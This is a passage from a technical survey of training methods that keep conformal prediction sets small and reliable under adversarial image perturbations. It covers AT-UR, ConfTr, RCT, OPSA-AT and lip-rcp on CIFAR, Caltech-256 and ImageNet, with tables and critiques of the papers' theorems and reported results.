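| 2 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 4.9 | 3.4 |
| 11 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| 21 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 51 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 81 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Examples gain the most weight when their true label ranks near the top but not first. Liu and colleagues call these examples promising. They reason that an example whose true label ranks first needs no extra help, and that one whose true label ranks far down is probably an outlier the model cannot learn. On CIFAR-100, examples whose true label ranked second to nineteenth were the majority for much of training, especially in the first 30 of the 60 epochs. Without the added 1, examples the model classifies correctly would have no weight.

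AT-Beta-EM combines the two:

loss = weight × (−ln p_y) + 0.3 × H(p).

The weight does not apply to the entropy penalty, so the penalty counts for relatively less here than in AT-EM. When the true label ranks fourth, the ratio of penalty weight to cross-entropy weight falls from 0.3 to about 0.06. This may be one reason the gains from the two changes are not additive.

### Focal weighting and label smoothing

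If the diagnosis is right, flattening the predictions or concentrating on the hardest examples should enlarge the sets. Liu and colleagues tried both, again with PGD-100.

A weight of √z, modelled on the focal loss from object detection, emphasises the hardest examples. With 100 labels, an example gets a weight of 0.1 if its true label ranks second, 0.5 if it ranks 26th and 0.9 if it ranks 82nd. With this weight, the average set grew from 23.8 labels to 27.2 on CIFAR-100 and from 43.2 to 48.4 on Caltech-256, while coverage barely changed.

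The experiment doesn't clearly show what Liu and colleagues conclude, that promising examples matter for set size and hard ones do not. Their code counts ranks from zero. If the focal version does too, an example whose true label ranks first gets zero weight and drops out of training until another label outranks the true one. The larger sets could then come from ignoring correct examples as well as from emphasizing hard ones.

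In a later paper, *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Training with Provably Controllable Learning Bounds*, Jia, Shi and colleagues (2025) also give hard examples more weight. Three of the five authors also worked on AT-UR. The method multiplies the cross-entropy by the true label's rank, so the weight is 1 for first place and 50 for fiftieth. For a ResNet on clean CIFAR-100 images, the average APS set shrank from 3.98 labels with ordinary training to 3.08. Across three image datasets and two networks, with HPS and APS, the sets were on average 21% smaller than those of the best competing method.

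These results don't necessarily conflict, because Jia and colleagues did not attack their images. In ordinary training, a network can eventually rank the correct label first for most training images, so few examples keep a very large weight. In adversarial training on CIFAR-100, the network still misclassified more than half of the training images under attack at the end of training, and heavy weights on the worst of them could dominate the loss. Using Jia and colleagues' weights in adversarial training would directly test whether weights need to fall again at high ranks or only need to stay above zero for correct examples.

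The test of entropy used label smoothing, which trains the model to give the true label slightly less than 100% probability and spread the rest over the other labels. On Caltech-256, the average set grew from 43.2 labels to 46.4 even though coverage fell from 91.4% to 90.2%, so the difference would be larger at equal coverage. Xi and colleagues found a stronger effect on clean CIFAR-100 images, where label smoothing raised the average APS set from 4.91 labels to 11.9 at 90% coverage, while top-1 accuracy rose by one point.

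### The theorem behind the Beta weights

Liu and colleagues' Theorem 5.1 states that a Beta-weighted loss is an upper bound on the average set size. Write ℓ_k for the average cross-entropy over images on which the true label has rank k. The claim is

average set size ≤ Σ σ_k × ℓ_k,

where the sum runs over all ranks and σ_k follows the Beta density with a = 1.1 and b = 5. The proof first bounds set size by the average rank of the true label, leaving out ranks beyond a certain cut-off. It then bounds this average rank by the sum of losses. Both steps have problems.

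What the first step actually proves is

average set size ≤ K(1−α) + average rank.

Liu and colleagues drop K(1−α) because training can't change it. With 100 labels and a 90% target, the dropped term is 90, as many labels as the weighted coin returns. Without this term, the inequality can fail. For example, a ten-class model might always rank the true label first, giving it a probability of 0.90 on half of the images and 0.19 on the other half, where every other label gets 0.09. The true label's average rank is 1. With the version of APS in the proof, which omits the random number u, the threshold is 0.90. The sets then have one label on the confident images and eight on the others, averaging 4.5.

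The second step needs constants that depend on the trained model. The appendix gives

σ_k = 0.6 × γ × ξ × (Beta density at k/(K+1)),

where γ must be large enough that ℓ_k ≥ k/γ at every rank up to the cut-off, and ξ must be large enough that the share of images with rank k is at most ξ(1 − k/(K+1))⁴. Liu and colleagues checked that γ = 10 and ξ = 0.5 work for one adversarially trained CIFAR-100 model. But the constants can move as the model learns. If training lowers every ℓ_k by 10%, the smallest valid γ rises by 11%, and the bound stays exactly where it was. A lower loss therefore need not mean a lower bound.

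The sum also differs from the loss that AT-Beta minimises. In training, a rank counts in proportion to the number of examples that have it, whereas the theorem gives each rank that occurs its full Beta weight, however rare it is. This makes the sum large. A label in place k has a probability of at most 1/k, so ℓ_k is at least ln k. With 100 labels, if every rank occurs, the sum is at least about 250 even when the constant in front of the Beta density is 1, and at least about 750 with the constants from the CIFAR-100 check. No set can have more than 100 labels, so the inequality holds for any model.

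The theorem thus gives no reason to expect that minimising the Beta-weighted loss shrinks the sets. The idea that the true label's rank is a sensible training target survives, and Jia and colleagues prove a cleaner version of part of it. If the true label has rank R, at least R labels have a probability of p_y or more, so R × p_y ≤ 1. Since −ln p_y ≥ 1 − p_y, it follows that

R × (−ln p_y) ≥ R − R × p_y ≥ R − 1.

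Their rank-weighted loss is therefore always at least the average rank minus one, with no constants to fit.

Jia and colleagues also keep the K(1−α) term when they go from rank to set size. They argue that a set containing the true label has at most K labels, while a set that misses it contains only labels ranked above it, so fewer than R. The resulting bound exceeds 91 labels on CIFAR-100, where their measured HPS sets averaged between 2 and 3 labels. These numbers are hard to reconcile with their description of the connection as tight. The evidence for both kinds of weighting is experimental.

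### Set sizes at about 90% coverage

PGD-100 again allows the fairest comparison. The table gives Liu and colleagues' average APS set sizes at 8/255, with coverage in brackets.

| Dataset | Plain adversarial training | AT-EM | AT-Beta | AT-Beta-EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.10 (90.6%) | 3.05 (90.4%) | 3.11 (90.5%) | 3.10 (90.7%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.8 (90.5%) | 22.1 (90.4%) | 22.6 (90.1%) | 22.5 (90.4%) |
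| Caltech-256 | 43.2 (91.4%) | 41.4 (91.1%) | 35.4 (90.2%) | 36.2 (90.8%) |
| CUB-200 | 37.4 (90.3%) | 34.8 (90.1%) | 35.3 (90.2%) | 33.1 (90.3%) |

On CIFAR-10, the best gain is 0.05 labels, which is smaller than the standard deviation between trials. The gains on CIFAR-100 and CUB-200 are clearer but modest. They also look slightly better than a user should expect, because the best of the three variants differs between datasets and is known only after testing.

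The large gain on Caltech-256 comes partly from lower coverage, which was 1.2 percentage points lower for AT-Beta than for plain training. Most of the gain probably remains at equal coverage, since AT-Beta with b = 6 averaged 38.5 labels at 91.0% coverage, still 11% fewer than plain training. Changing b among 3, 4 and 5 made little difference, with averages between 35.2 and 35.6 labels. Liu and colleagues also varied the threshold on three datasets and found smaller sets than with plain training over a wide range of coverage.

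Some gains look larger under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, AT-Beta cut the average set size from 14.3 labels to 11.6, or by 19%, compared with 5% under PGD-100. Coverage also fell, from 92.0% to 91.2%, so part of the difference comes from exceeding the coverage target by less.

The attack also affects which variant looks best. Based on the AutoAttack results, Liu and colleagues recommend trying AT-Beta or AT-Beta-EM first with plain adversarial training. But under PGD-100, AT-EM gave smaller sets than AT-Beta on all four datasets except Caltech-256. Someone worried about an attack that alters every image therefore has good reason to also test AT-EM.

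The same changes also reduce set size with other kinds of adversarial training. With Fair-AT, the combined loss gave the smallest sets on all four datasets under PGD-100, including 33.6 labels on Caltech-256, down from 41.5. With TRADES, the entropy penalty reduced the average set size from 44.8 to 38.8 on Caltech-256 and from 52.2 to 45.0 on CUB-200. Plain adversarial training with an unmodified loss gave smaller sets on CUB-200, at 37.4 labels, so the choice of base method can matter more than the penalty.

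On clean images, AT-Beta reduced the average set size from 6.19 labels to 5.21 on CIFAR-100 and from 13.9 to 9.8 on Caltech-256, with coverage about 0.6 points lower on both. The entropy penalty was less reliable. Combined with TRADES on CIFAR-100, it raised the average set size from 8.17 labels to 10.04, although coverage fell slightly.

### The loss in top-1 accuracy

Smaller sets came with more top-1 errors under attack. All three variants had lower accuracy under PGD-100 than plain adversarial training on all four datasets, by 0.2 to 3.5 percentage points. The largest drop was on CIFAR-10, from 50.2% to 46.7% with AT-Beta-EM, and the sets there did not shrink. Accuracy on clean images changed by less than one point.

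The Beta weights probably cause some of this loss. With 100 labels and b = 5, an example's weight drops from 4.8 to 1 when its true label moves from second place to first. Training then does little to widen that label's lead, and a strong attack can easily reverse a narrow lead.

The entropy penalty lowered accuracy much more when combined with TRADES. On Caltech-256, accuracy fell from 69.6% to 57.2% on clean images and from 47.1% to 39.6% under attack, yet the sets under attack shrank by 13%. As with MART, set size did not track accuracy, which supports the diagnosis. The loss of accuracy also makes this combination a poor choice for anyone who acts on the top label.

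Liu and colleagues argue that top-1 accuracy isn't relevant when the output is a set. That is reasonable if the user treats all labels in the set alike, but many systems would show the most likely label first, and then the lost accuracy matters. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy figures for TRADES with Beta weights are identical to those for AT-Beta, including the standard deviations, which suggests a copying error.

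### Other attacks and larger radii

A model with an entropy penalty might look good only because PGD isn't designed to raise entropy. Liu and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-100 by running their entropy-maximising attack on the same trained models, also for 100 steps.

| Base method | No change | Entropy penalty | Beta weights | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 23.8 | 21.8 | 22.9 | 22.6 |
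| Fair-AT | 23.9 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 22.3 |
| TRADES | 27.7 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 26.1 |

Coverage was between 90.1% and 90.7% throughout. The gains were about the same as under PGD-100, so the penalty's benefit does not seem to depend on the attack ignoring entropy. But the test covers only one dataset, and *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* describes AT-UR without testing it against OPSA.

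A larger radius is a more serious problem. Liu and colleagues tested their Caltech-256 models, trained at 8/255, with PGD-100 at other radii.

| Test radius | Plain adversarial training | AT-EM | AT-Beta | AT-Beta-EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 21.9 | 21.6 | 17.2 | 17.6 |
| 12/255 | 78.8 | 76.4 | 79.8 | 74.4 |
| 16/255 | 136.9 | 132.2 | 142.2 | 131.6 |

At radii of 12/255 and 16/255, AT-Beta gave slightly larger sets than plain training. The two variants with an entropy penalty gave slightly smaller sets, but these differences are about the size of the variation between trials. Liu and colleagues say their method is consistently better across radii, but this is true only for the variants with the penalty.

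The shape of the Beta weights may explain the change. With Caltech-256's 257 labels and b = 5, the weight is above 3 from second place to about 57th, and falls toward 1 after that. An attack at 16/255 probably pushes many true labels well below 57th place, where AT-Beta gave them little extra weight. Training at the larger radius might restore the benefit, but Liu and colleagues did not try it.

### Comparison with uniform conformal scores

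To make the model less overconfident, Einbinder and colleagues (2022) hold back part of the training data, compute conformal scores on it during training, and penalise the largest gap between the distribution of those scores and a uniform distribution. Liu and colleagues added this penalty to adversarial training, called the result Conformal AT, and compared it with AT-Beta.

For this test, they trained a ResNet-50 from random weights on CIFAR-100 for 120 epochs, with 45,000 images for training and 5,000 held back for the conformal loss. They averaged the results of three runs for each method.

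| Training | Average set size | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 33.4 | 89.8% |
| Conformal AT | 35.3 | 90.4% |
| AT-Beta | 30.2 | 89.8% |

At the same coverage, AT-Beta's sets were 10% smaller than plain training's, so its benefit does not depend on a pretrained network. Conformal AT's sets were larger than plain training's, though its coverage was also half a point higher. A penalty against overconfidence may raise entropy, so this result is at least consistent with the diagnosis.

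On clean images, however, Jia and colleagues found that Einbinder and colleagues' penalty made the sets smaller. For their CIFAR-100 ResNet, the average set size fell from 3.98 labels to 3.49 with APS and from 3.39 to 2.91 with HPS. Jia and colleagues also used a different network and computed the training penalty from HPS scores, so we can't tell from the two experiments whether the attack reversed the effect.

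## Training with the conformal procedure or the certificate in the loop

AT-UR tries to shrink prediction sets indirectly, by changing the entropy or the example weights, and never computes a threshold or forms a set during training. Conformal training instead runs a smoothed version of the whole conformal procedure on every batch and penalises the size of the resulting sets. Two later methods add robustness to this loop, RCT with a certificate and OPSA-AT with an attack. A third, lip-rcp, builds the certificate into the network and doesn't use the loop.

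### Conformal training on clean images

Gradient descent cannot easily minimise set size directly. A label is either in the set or out of it, so a tiny change to the model's weights usually leaves the size unchanged and gives no training signal. *Learning Optimal Conformal Classifiers* (Stutz, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with smooth approximations. Its method, ConfTr, repeats four steps for each batch.

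1. Split the batch at random into two halves.
2. Score the true labels in the first half and compute the threshold with a smooth version of sorting, so that it responds gradually to changes in the scores.
3. For each image in the second half, give every label k a soft membership c_k between 0 and 1.
4. Compute the loss from the soft memberships and adjust the weights, including their effect on the threshold.

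If p_k is the probability of label k and t is the cut-off on probabilities, the soft membership is

c_k = 1 / (1 + e^(−(p_k − t)/T)).

The temperature T controls how sharply membership changes at the cut-off. Suppose the probabilities are 0.48 for cat, 0.42 for fox and 0.10 for dog, and the cut-off is 0.40. With T = 0.1, the memberships are 0.69, 0.55 and 0.05, which gives a soft set size of 1.29. With T = 0.01, the soft set size is 1.88, close to the actual set size of 2.

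The two losses for an image with true label y are

size loss = max(0, Σ c_k − 1)

classification loss = 1 − c_y,

and training minimises the classification loss plus λ times the size loss. The size loss does not penalise a set with a single label. In the example with T = 0.1, it is 0.29, and if the photograph shows a fox, the classification loss is 0.45. A more general classification loss also penalises chosen wrong labels, for example to keep two easily confused diseases out of the same set.

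Recalibrating on every batch matters because a model trained with a fixed cut-off could shrink its sets by lowering all its scores below that cut-off. Stutz and colleagues compared ConfTr with an earlier method by Bellotti that uses a fixed cut-off during training. On MNIST, CIFAR-100 and EMNIST (a dataset of handwritten letters), Bellotti's method with HPS gave larger sets than ordinary training.

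After training, the user discards the training thresholds and calibrates on held-out data as usual, so the coverage guarantee is the same as for any other base model. The table gives average set sizes at a 99% target, with both losses in use.

| Dataset | HPS, ordinary training | HPS, ConfTr | APS, ordinary training | APS, ConfTr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.23 | 2.11 | 2.50 | 2.14 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.05 | 1.67 | 2.36 | 1.72 |
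| EMNIST | 2.66 | 2.49 | 4.23 | 2.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.93 | 2.84 | 3.30 | 2.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.63 | 10.44 | 16.62 | 12.73 |

ConfTr's gains are larger with APS, but on EMNIST and CIFAR-100, switching from APS to HPS saves more labels than ConfTr does. On the CIFAR datasets, ConfTr trained only a linear layer on top of a pretrained network, which may be why its gains with HPS are small. Without the classification loss, the CIFAR-100 sets grew slightly, to 10.78 labels. When Stutz and colleagues trained whole networks from scratch, the sets shrank, but top-1 accuracy was sometimes 2–6% lower.

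Conformal training also needs large batches. On MNIST, training failed to converge with batches of 100, which leave 50 images to set the threshold. At a 99% target, the threshold should be the 51st smallest score, but there are only 50 scores. Large batches are harder to handle in robust training because each image needs several noisy copies or an attack.

### RCT: the raised threshold in the loop

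A model trained with ConfTr can be a poor base for a certificate. Yan and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with smoothed HPS scores and a threshold raised for a radius of 0.125, but without the correction for sampling. The average set had 2.11 labels with the original noise-trained network and 3.50 after ConfTr. They attribute the increase to ConfTr not being designed for smoothing. It probably tuned the last layer to noise-free images, while the certificate depends on scores for noisy ones.

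Robust conformal training (RCT) puts the smoothing and the raised threshold into the training loop. It averages each label's HPS score over eight noisy copies of the image and converts the average to the smoothed score s_k with Φ⁻¹. It then computes a soft threshold τ from half the batch and raises it by ε/σ, so the soft membership becomes

c_k = 1 / (1 + e^(−(τ + ε/σ − s_k)/T)).

The two losses are the same as in ConfTr. The size loss now also penalises labels that enter the set only because of the allowance for the radius, so minimising it tends to move wrong labels away from the threshold. In the same CIFAR-10 experiment, RCT reduced the average set size from 2.11 labels to 1.93.

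RCT's training loop leaves out the correction for sampling error, which would be too large to use there. With eight copies and β = 0.001, Hoeffding's bound on the error is 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1, and applying it twice would put every label in every set. RCT therefore trains the model to reduce only part of the increase in set size that the final certificate causes.

The next table compares PTT alone with PTT and RCT together. The certified sizes include the correction for 256 copies.

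| Dataset and score | PTT, certified | PTT and RCT, certified | PTT, no correction | PTT and RCT, no correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, HPS | 2.29 | 2.29 | 1.78 | 1.86 |
| CIFAR-10, APS | 2.69 | 2.82 | 2.20 | 1.90 |
| CIFAR-100, HPS | 26.06 | 18.30 | 10.78 | 10.61 |
| CIFAR-100, APS | 21.96 | 20.01 | 12.78 | 12.32 |

The one large gain, on CIFAR-100 with HPS, comes almost entirely from the sampling correction. Without the correction, RCT saved 0.17 labels, less than the variation between random splits. With the correction, the standard deviation across splits fell from 15.5 labels to 1.1, which suggests that RCT prevented the occasional split on which every set contained all 100 labels. If this would have happened on two of the 50 splits, preventing it accounts for about 3 of the 7.8 labels saved.

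RCT apparently lowered the threshold enough to leave more room for the correction. Using more noisy copies has the same benefit without retraining. PTT alone averaged 13.6 labels with 512 copies, compared with 18.3 for RCT with 256.

The unchanged CIFAR-10 result with HPS is hard to trust. The two averages agree to three decimal places, as do their standard deviations, which is unlikely for networks with different last layers. Yan and colleagues also tested five other combinations of radius and noise on CIFAR-10, using HPS and the Bernstein bound. Adding RCT to PTT made the certified sets slightly larger in four of the five.

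PTT may cancel part of the benefit of RCT. RCT trains on untransformed HPS scores, and it can lower its loss by ranking labels better or by spacing the scores better. PTT then replaces the scores with ranks, which discards the spacing. The uncorrected HPS results on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation. RCT alone cut the average set size by 8%, PTT alone by 16%, and the two together by 12%. The APS results fit less well, since the combination beat either method alone before the sampling correction. Training with PTT inside the loop would test the explanation directly.

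RCT retrains only the last layer, for 150 epochs. On CIFAR-10 this took about 95 minutes on two V100 GPUs, compared with 50 minutes for ConfTr, mostly because of the noisy copies. Yan and colleagues did not run RCT on ImageNet.

### OPSA-AT: an attack on set size in the loop

*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* trains the model against an attack instead of using a certificate. The attack, OPSA, searches for the change to the input, within the radius, that makes the prediction set largest. The attacker does not know the user's threshold, so OPSA maximises a smoothed count of the labels that the model rates above the true one, which is a differentiable stand-in for the true label's rank.

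A cross-entropy attack can succeed by raising one wrong label far above the true one, while OPSA gains more from raising many wrong labels slightly above it. On the CIFAR models trained with plain adversarial training, TRADES or MART, OPSA's sets were only 0.7% to 4% larger than those of a 40-step PGD attack.

The defence, OPSA-AT, sets up a game on each batch. OPSA alters the images in one part of the batch, the other part supplies the threshold, and the model then adjusts its weights to keep the sets small on the altered images. With soft memberships c_k computed from the logits, the training loss is

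−c_y + (sum of c_k over wrong labels) + λ × (sum of c_k over all labels).

The first two terms are the classification loss, and the last is the size loss. The true label's membership has a total weight of λ − 1 and each wrong label's has a total weight of λ + 1, so the loss favours including the true label only if λ is below 1.

The paper's equation for the total loss has the signs of its first two terms reversed, so minimising it as printed would push the true label out of the set. The text correctly describes the classification part as something to maximise, so the error is probably only in the equation.

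OPSA-AT computes an exact threshold on each batch instead of a soft one. A variant with a soft threshold gave slightly larger sets on CIFAR-10, with 3.37 labels compared with 3.11 under OPSA. The published algorithm computes the threshold from unaltered images, although the experiments calibrate the finished model on attacked ones, so training simulates a different calibration from the one used afterwards.

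The experiments used an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and a 90% coverage target, with a ResNet-34 on the CIFAR datasets and a ResNet-50 on mini-ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet. The table gives average set sizes, with coverage in brackets.

| Dataset | Test images | Plain adversarial training | TRADES | MART | OPSA-AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Clean | 4.15 (89.4%) | 1.51 (89.7%) | 1.29 (89.4%) | 1.24 (89.3%) |
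| CIFAR-10 | PGD-40 | 4.47 (88.8%) | 3.97 (89.4%) | 5.19 (89.0%) | 3.24 (89.3%) |
| CIFAR-10 | OPSA | 4.50 (89.1%) | 4.02 (89.6%) | 5.40 (90.5%) | 3.11 (89.5%) |
| CIFAR-100 | Clean | 32.9 (89.0%) | 8.8 (90.5%) | 8.7 (89.2%) | 8.4 (89.4%) |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD-40 | 38.2 (89.3%) | 32.0 (90.3%) | 35.1 (90.8%) | 33.7 (90.2%) |
| CIFAR-100 | OPSA | 39.2 (89.8%) | 32.3 (90.3%) | 35.4 (90.5%) | 32.1 (89.2%) |
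| mini-ImageNet | Clean | 56.6 (90.3%) | 10.9 (89.2%) | 11.3 (90.2%) | 17.0 (89.7%) |
| mini-ImageNet | PGD-40 | 39.6 (91.2%) | 43.2 (90.9%) | 30.5 (89.5%) | 27.4 (88.8%) |
| mini-ImageNet | OPSA | 40.0 (91.3%) | 44.1 (90.3%) | 30.8 (89.6%) | 27.6 (90.0%) |

These coverage figures come from calibration on attacked data, so they are measured rather than certified. Coverage is close to 90% even on clean images, which indicates that each row has its own threshold. The table therefore doesn't show what happens when an attacker uses an attack that the user did not calibrate against.

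OPSA-AT clearly gave the smallest sets under attack on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, its sets were about the same size as those from TRADES. They were 0.2 labels smaller under OPSA, but with coverage 1.1 percentage points lower, and they were 1.7 labels larger under PGD-40. A model trained against OPSA seems to resist OPSA a little better than PGD, so testing it only with OPSA would overstate its robustness.

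The models trained with plain adversarial training were weak, which makes the comparison with them less informative. The plain model classified 48% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 90% for the one that Liu and colleagues trained at the same radius. On clean mini-ImageNet images, it performed almost at chance. The paper used only the training part of mini-ImageNet, and another of its models had an accuracy of 1.56%, or 1 in 64, which implies 64 classes. With that many classes, the weighted coin would average 57.6 labels, about the same as the plain model's 56.6.

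OPSA-AT was not always best on mini-ImageNet either. MART gave smaller sets on clean images and under several attacks, including Square, an attack that needs no gradients, where its sets had 14.5 labels compared with 21.8 for OPSA-AT. The reported accuracies can't help explain this, because OPSA-AT's figures for mini-ImageNet and CIFAR-100 are identical under every attack, so the figures for at least one of the datasets must be wrong.

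The paper's tables do not include AT-UR. The closest available comparison is with the ResNet-50 that Liu and colleagues trained from random weights on CIFAR-100, whose prediction sets averaged 30.2 labels with AT-Beta. Those of OPSA-AT averaged 33.7 under PGD-40. The networks, scores and attacks differed, but these figures give no reason to prefer OPSA-AT to AT-UR.

It is also unclear whether OPSA-AT's gain on CIFAR-10 comes from the attack or from the loss. The paper does not test the conformal loss with PGD images or cross-entropy with OPSA images, and either experiment would answer the question.

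The paper also measures adaptivity by grouping test images by the size of their prediction sets and reporting the largest gap between any group's coverage and 90%. On CIFAR-100 under OPSA, this gap was 3 percentage points for OPSA-AT, 7 for plain adversarial training and 9 for TRADES, so small sets were about as reliable as large ones with OPSA-AT. The comparison didn't include a normally trained model, so it doesn't show whether adversarial training itself helps or harms adaptivity.

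On one A100 GPU, OPSA-AT took 1,642 seconds to train on 100 batches of CIFAR-10, 1,689 seconds for CIFAR-100 and 2,024 seconds for mini-ImageNet. This is 1.1 to 2.5 times as long as plain adversarial training and about five times as long as TRADES. The paper recommends calibration subsets of 5 to 10 images per class, or 500 to 1,000 images for CIFAR-100, but hardware limited its own CIFAR-100 batches to 200 images.

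### lip-rcp: a network that cannot change quickly

Smoothing and verification both work out how far an attack can move a trained network's scores. Massena and colleagues limit this movement in advance by constraining the network itself. A network is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input, and their method, lip-rcp, uses networks with L = 1 in the ℓ2 norm.

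Multiplying the limits of the separate layers gives a valid limit for the whole network. If one layer can double distances and the next can triple them, the two together can increase distances at most sixfold. In an ordinary deep network, this product is far too large to be useful. The networks in lip-rcp have layers that cannot increase distances, so the product is 1. Many of these layers are also close to orthogonal, meaning that they nearly preserve distances rather than shrink them. This keeps the true worst case near the limit, which makes the certificate less conservative.

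The score for label y is a sigmoid function of its logit f_y:

S(x, y) = 1 − sigmoid((f_y(x) − b)/T),

where b and T are constants. The certificate follows in three steps.

1. An attack within ε of the clean image changes the logit f_y by at most ε.
2. The sigmoid function has a maximum slope of 1/4, so the score changes by at most ε/(4T).
3. Including every label with a score of at most τ + ε/(4T) therefore guarantees robust coverage, by the same argument as for RSCP.

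The allowance has the same role as ε/σ in smoothing, but it needs no noisy copies and so no correction for sampling. Applying it to the calibration scores gives the same sets as applying it to the test scores, because adding a constant to every calibration score moves the threshold by that constant.

A tighter version skips the second step. The ordinary threshold on scores corresponds to a cut-off on logits, and an attack can lower the true label's logit by at most ε, so lowering the cut-off by ε is enough. With T = 0.1, ε = 0.03 and a score threshold of 0.9, the first version includes labels with logits up to 0.147 below the cut-off, while the tighter version includes only those up to 0.03 below it. The constants b and T no longer affect the sets. The increase in set size then depends only on how many labels have logits within ε below the cut-off, and it is small for a network that separates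 its logits widely.

The training loss encourages this separation by combining a hinge loss, which penalises the network when the true label's logit is not ahead by a chosen margin, with a term from optimal transport that pushes the classes apart. It does not include set size or a conformal threshold.

The table lists the certified sizes that Massena and colleagues report at a 90% target, along with results for CAS using 1,024 noisy copies.

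| Dataset and network | ℓ2 radius | lip-rcp | CAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG with 25 million parameters | 0.03 | 1.72 (94.9%) | – |
| CIFAR-10, VGG with 10.7 million parameters | 0.03 | 1.89 (92.8%) | 2.30 (94.6%) |
| ImageNet, separate networks | 0.02 | 111 (97.4%) | 1,000 (100%) |

On the smaller VGG, both methods used the same trained network, and a run took 10 seconds with lip-rcp and 2,615 seconds with CAS. Massena and colleagues give only a plot for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. They report smaller sets than every competitor on both datasets, including VRCP, whose published average set sizes were 22.5 and 72.5 labels.

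Those competitors do not include the best smoothing results. BinCP averaged 1.48 labels on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.06, twice the radius at which lip-rcp averaged 1.72. The difference is much greater on ImageNet, where PTT with 1,024 copies averaged 10.3 labels at a radius of 0.25, while lip-rcp averaged 111 at a radius less than a twelfth as large.

CAS had already returned every ImageNet label in earlier tests with 2,000 copies, so its full sets here are unsurprising. Massena and colleagues also calibrated it on only 200 images and apparently did not train its network on noisy images. The clear advantage of lip-rcp on ImageNet is speed, as it takes 0.012 seconds per image compared with 7.9 for CAS.

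Limiting a network's sensitivity usually lowers its accuracy, because the network cannot react strongly to small but meaningful details. The size of the drop is uncertain because Massena and colleagues do not give a matched comparison. One lip-rcp network classified 72.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, about 17 points below the 89.9% that Gendler and colleagues reported for an ordinary network with a different architecture. The lip-rcp network's ordinary sets averaged 2.07 labels, more than the certified sets in the table, so the networks in the table were very likely more accurate.

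The constraint adds little training time. In a test with a small network, it made training 20% slower with batches of 1,024 images and 10% slower with batches of 2,048. The extra work depends on the number of weights, not the number of images, so it takes up a smaller share of training time when batches are larger. After training, the constrained layers become ordinary weights, and a prediction takes one pass through the network.

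The certificate covers only ℓ2 attacks and doesn't apply to networks with standard attention layers, which have no global Lipschitz bound. The ℓ2 radius needed to cover ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is 58 times the radius in the table. Massena and colleagues leave larger radii to future work.

Their network can also bound how much coverage ordinary prediction sets lose under attack, without enlarging those sets.

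### Costs, guarantees and an untried combination

The three methods differ in what they minimise and in where their guarantees come from.

| | RCT | OPSA-AT | lip-rcp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Soft set size with a raised threshold | Soft set size on attacked images | Margin between logits |
| Robust coverage | Proved for ℓ2 attacks, with RSCP+ | Measured against the attack used in calibration | Proved for ℓ2 attacks |
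| Training cost | 1.9 times ConfTr | 1.1 to 2.5 times plain adversarial training | 10% to 20% more than an unconstrained network |
| Passes per test image | 256 or more | 1 | 1 |
| Average set size on CIFAR-10 | 2.29 at ℓ2 0.125 | 3.24 at ℓ∞ 8/255, under PGD-40 | 1.72 at ℓ2 0.03 |

The methods can't be ranked by set size because the radii and norms differ too much, but their guarantees are easier to compare. RCT's certificate comes from the smoothing and calibration after training and holds for any weights, so a failed training run makes the sets larger but not invalid. The lip-rcp certificate holds only if the network satisfies its Lipschitz limit. OPSA-AT has no certificate, though a user could add one by smoothing the finished model.

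Of the three methods, lip-rcp is the most attractive when the radius is small and computing time is tightly limited. When a user can run hundreds of passes per image, there is little reason to retrain with RCT, since more noisy copies or a newer certificate such as BinCP reduces set size more. OPSA-AT suits users who are concerned about large ℓ∞ attacks and accept empirically measured coverage, but TRADES did about as well on CIFAR-100 with much less training time.

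None of the three papers combines conformal training with a Lipschitz network, but the combination looks promising. The loop could compute a soft threshold on the logits, lower it by ε, and penalise the size of the resulting soft sets. Each image would need one pass, with no noisy copies and no attack. The training loss would include the full increase in set size caused by the certificate, which RCT can't do because of the sampling correction.

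A robust version would also need a way to weight different classes. ConfTr uses one weight λ for every class, which *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (Marani, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) criticises as too rigid. The paper's method, CaCT, gives each class its own weight and adjusts it during training according to how far the class's average soft set size is from a target. On a version of CIFAR-10 with very unequal class sizes, earlier conformal training methods gave the rare classes larger sets and lower coverage, and CaCT reduced both problems.

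Marani and colleagues developed CaCT for ordinary inputs. In adversarial training, the class weights would depend on the attack as well as the data, since an attack may enlarge the prediction sets of some classes far more than others. So weights learned against one attack might work poorly against another.

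## Weaker guarantees that keep sets small

A certified robust set must maintain coverage under every attack within the radius, including attacks that nobody is likely to find. Users can get smaller sets by accepting a weaker guarantee. They might require coverage under most changes to the input, accept lower coverage under attack with a known lower bound, prepare for one attack strength, or assume that the attacker can alter only some of the inputs.

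### Coverage under most random changes

Ghosh, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistically Robust Conformal Prediction*, replace the worst-case change with a random one. Write δ for a change that comes from a stated distribution and has an ℓ2 length of at most r. The requirement is

P(Y ∈ C(X + δ)) ≥ 90%,

where the probability is an average over changes as well as images. Their algorithm, aPRCP, takes a quantile of quantiles. With one possible setting, it works as follows.

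1. For each calibration image, draw 128 random changes and score the true label on each altered copy.
2. Find the score that 94.7% of these copies do not exceed.
3. Sort the resulting scores, one per calibration image, and take the one at the 95% position as the threshold.
4. For a new image, include every label with a score at or below the threshold.

For 95% of images, at least 94.7% of the changes leave the true label in the set, so overall coverage is at least about 90% (0.95 × 0.947). The proof assumes exact quantiles, so the guarantee is only approximate with 128 copies and a finite calibration set. A prediction takes one pass through the network, and the method works with any score.

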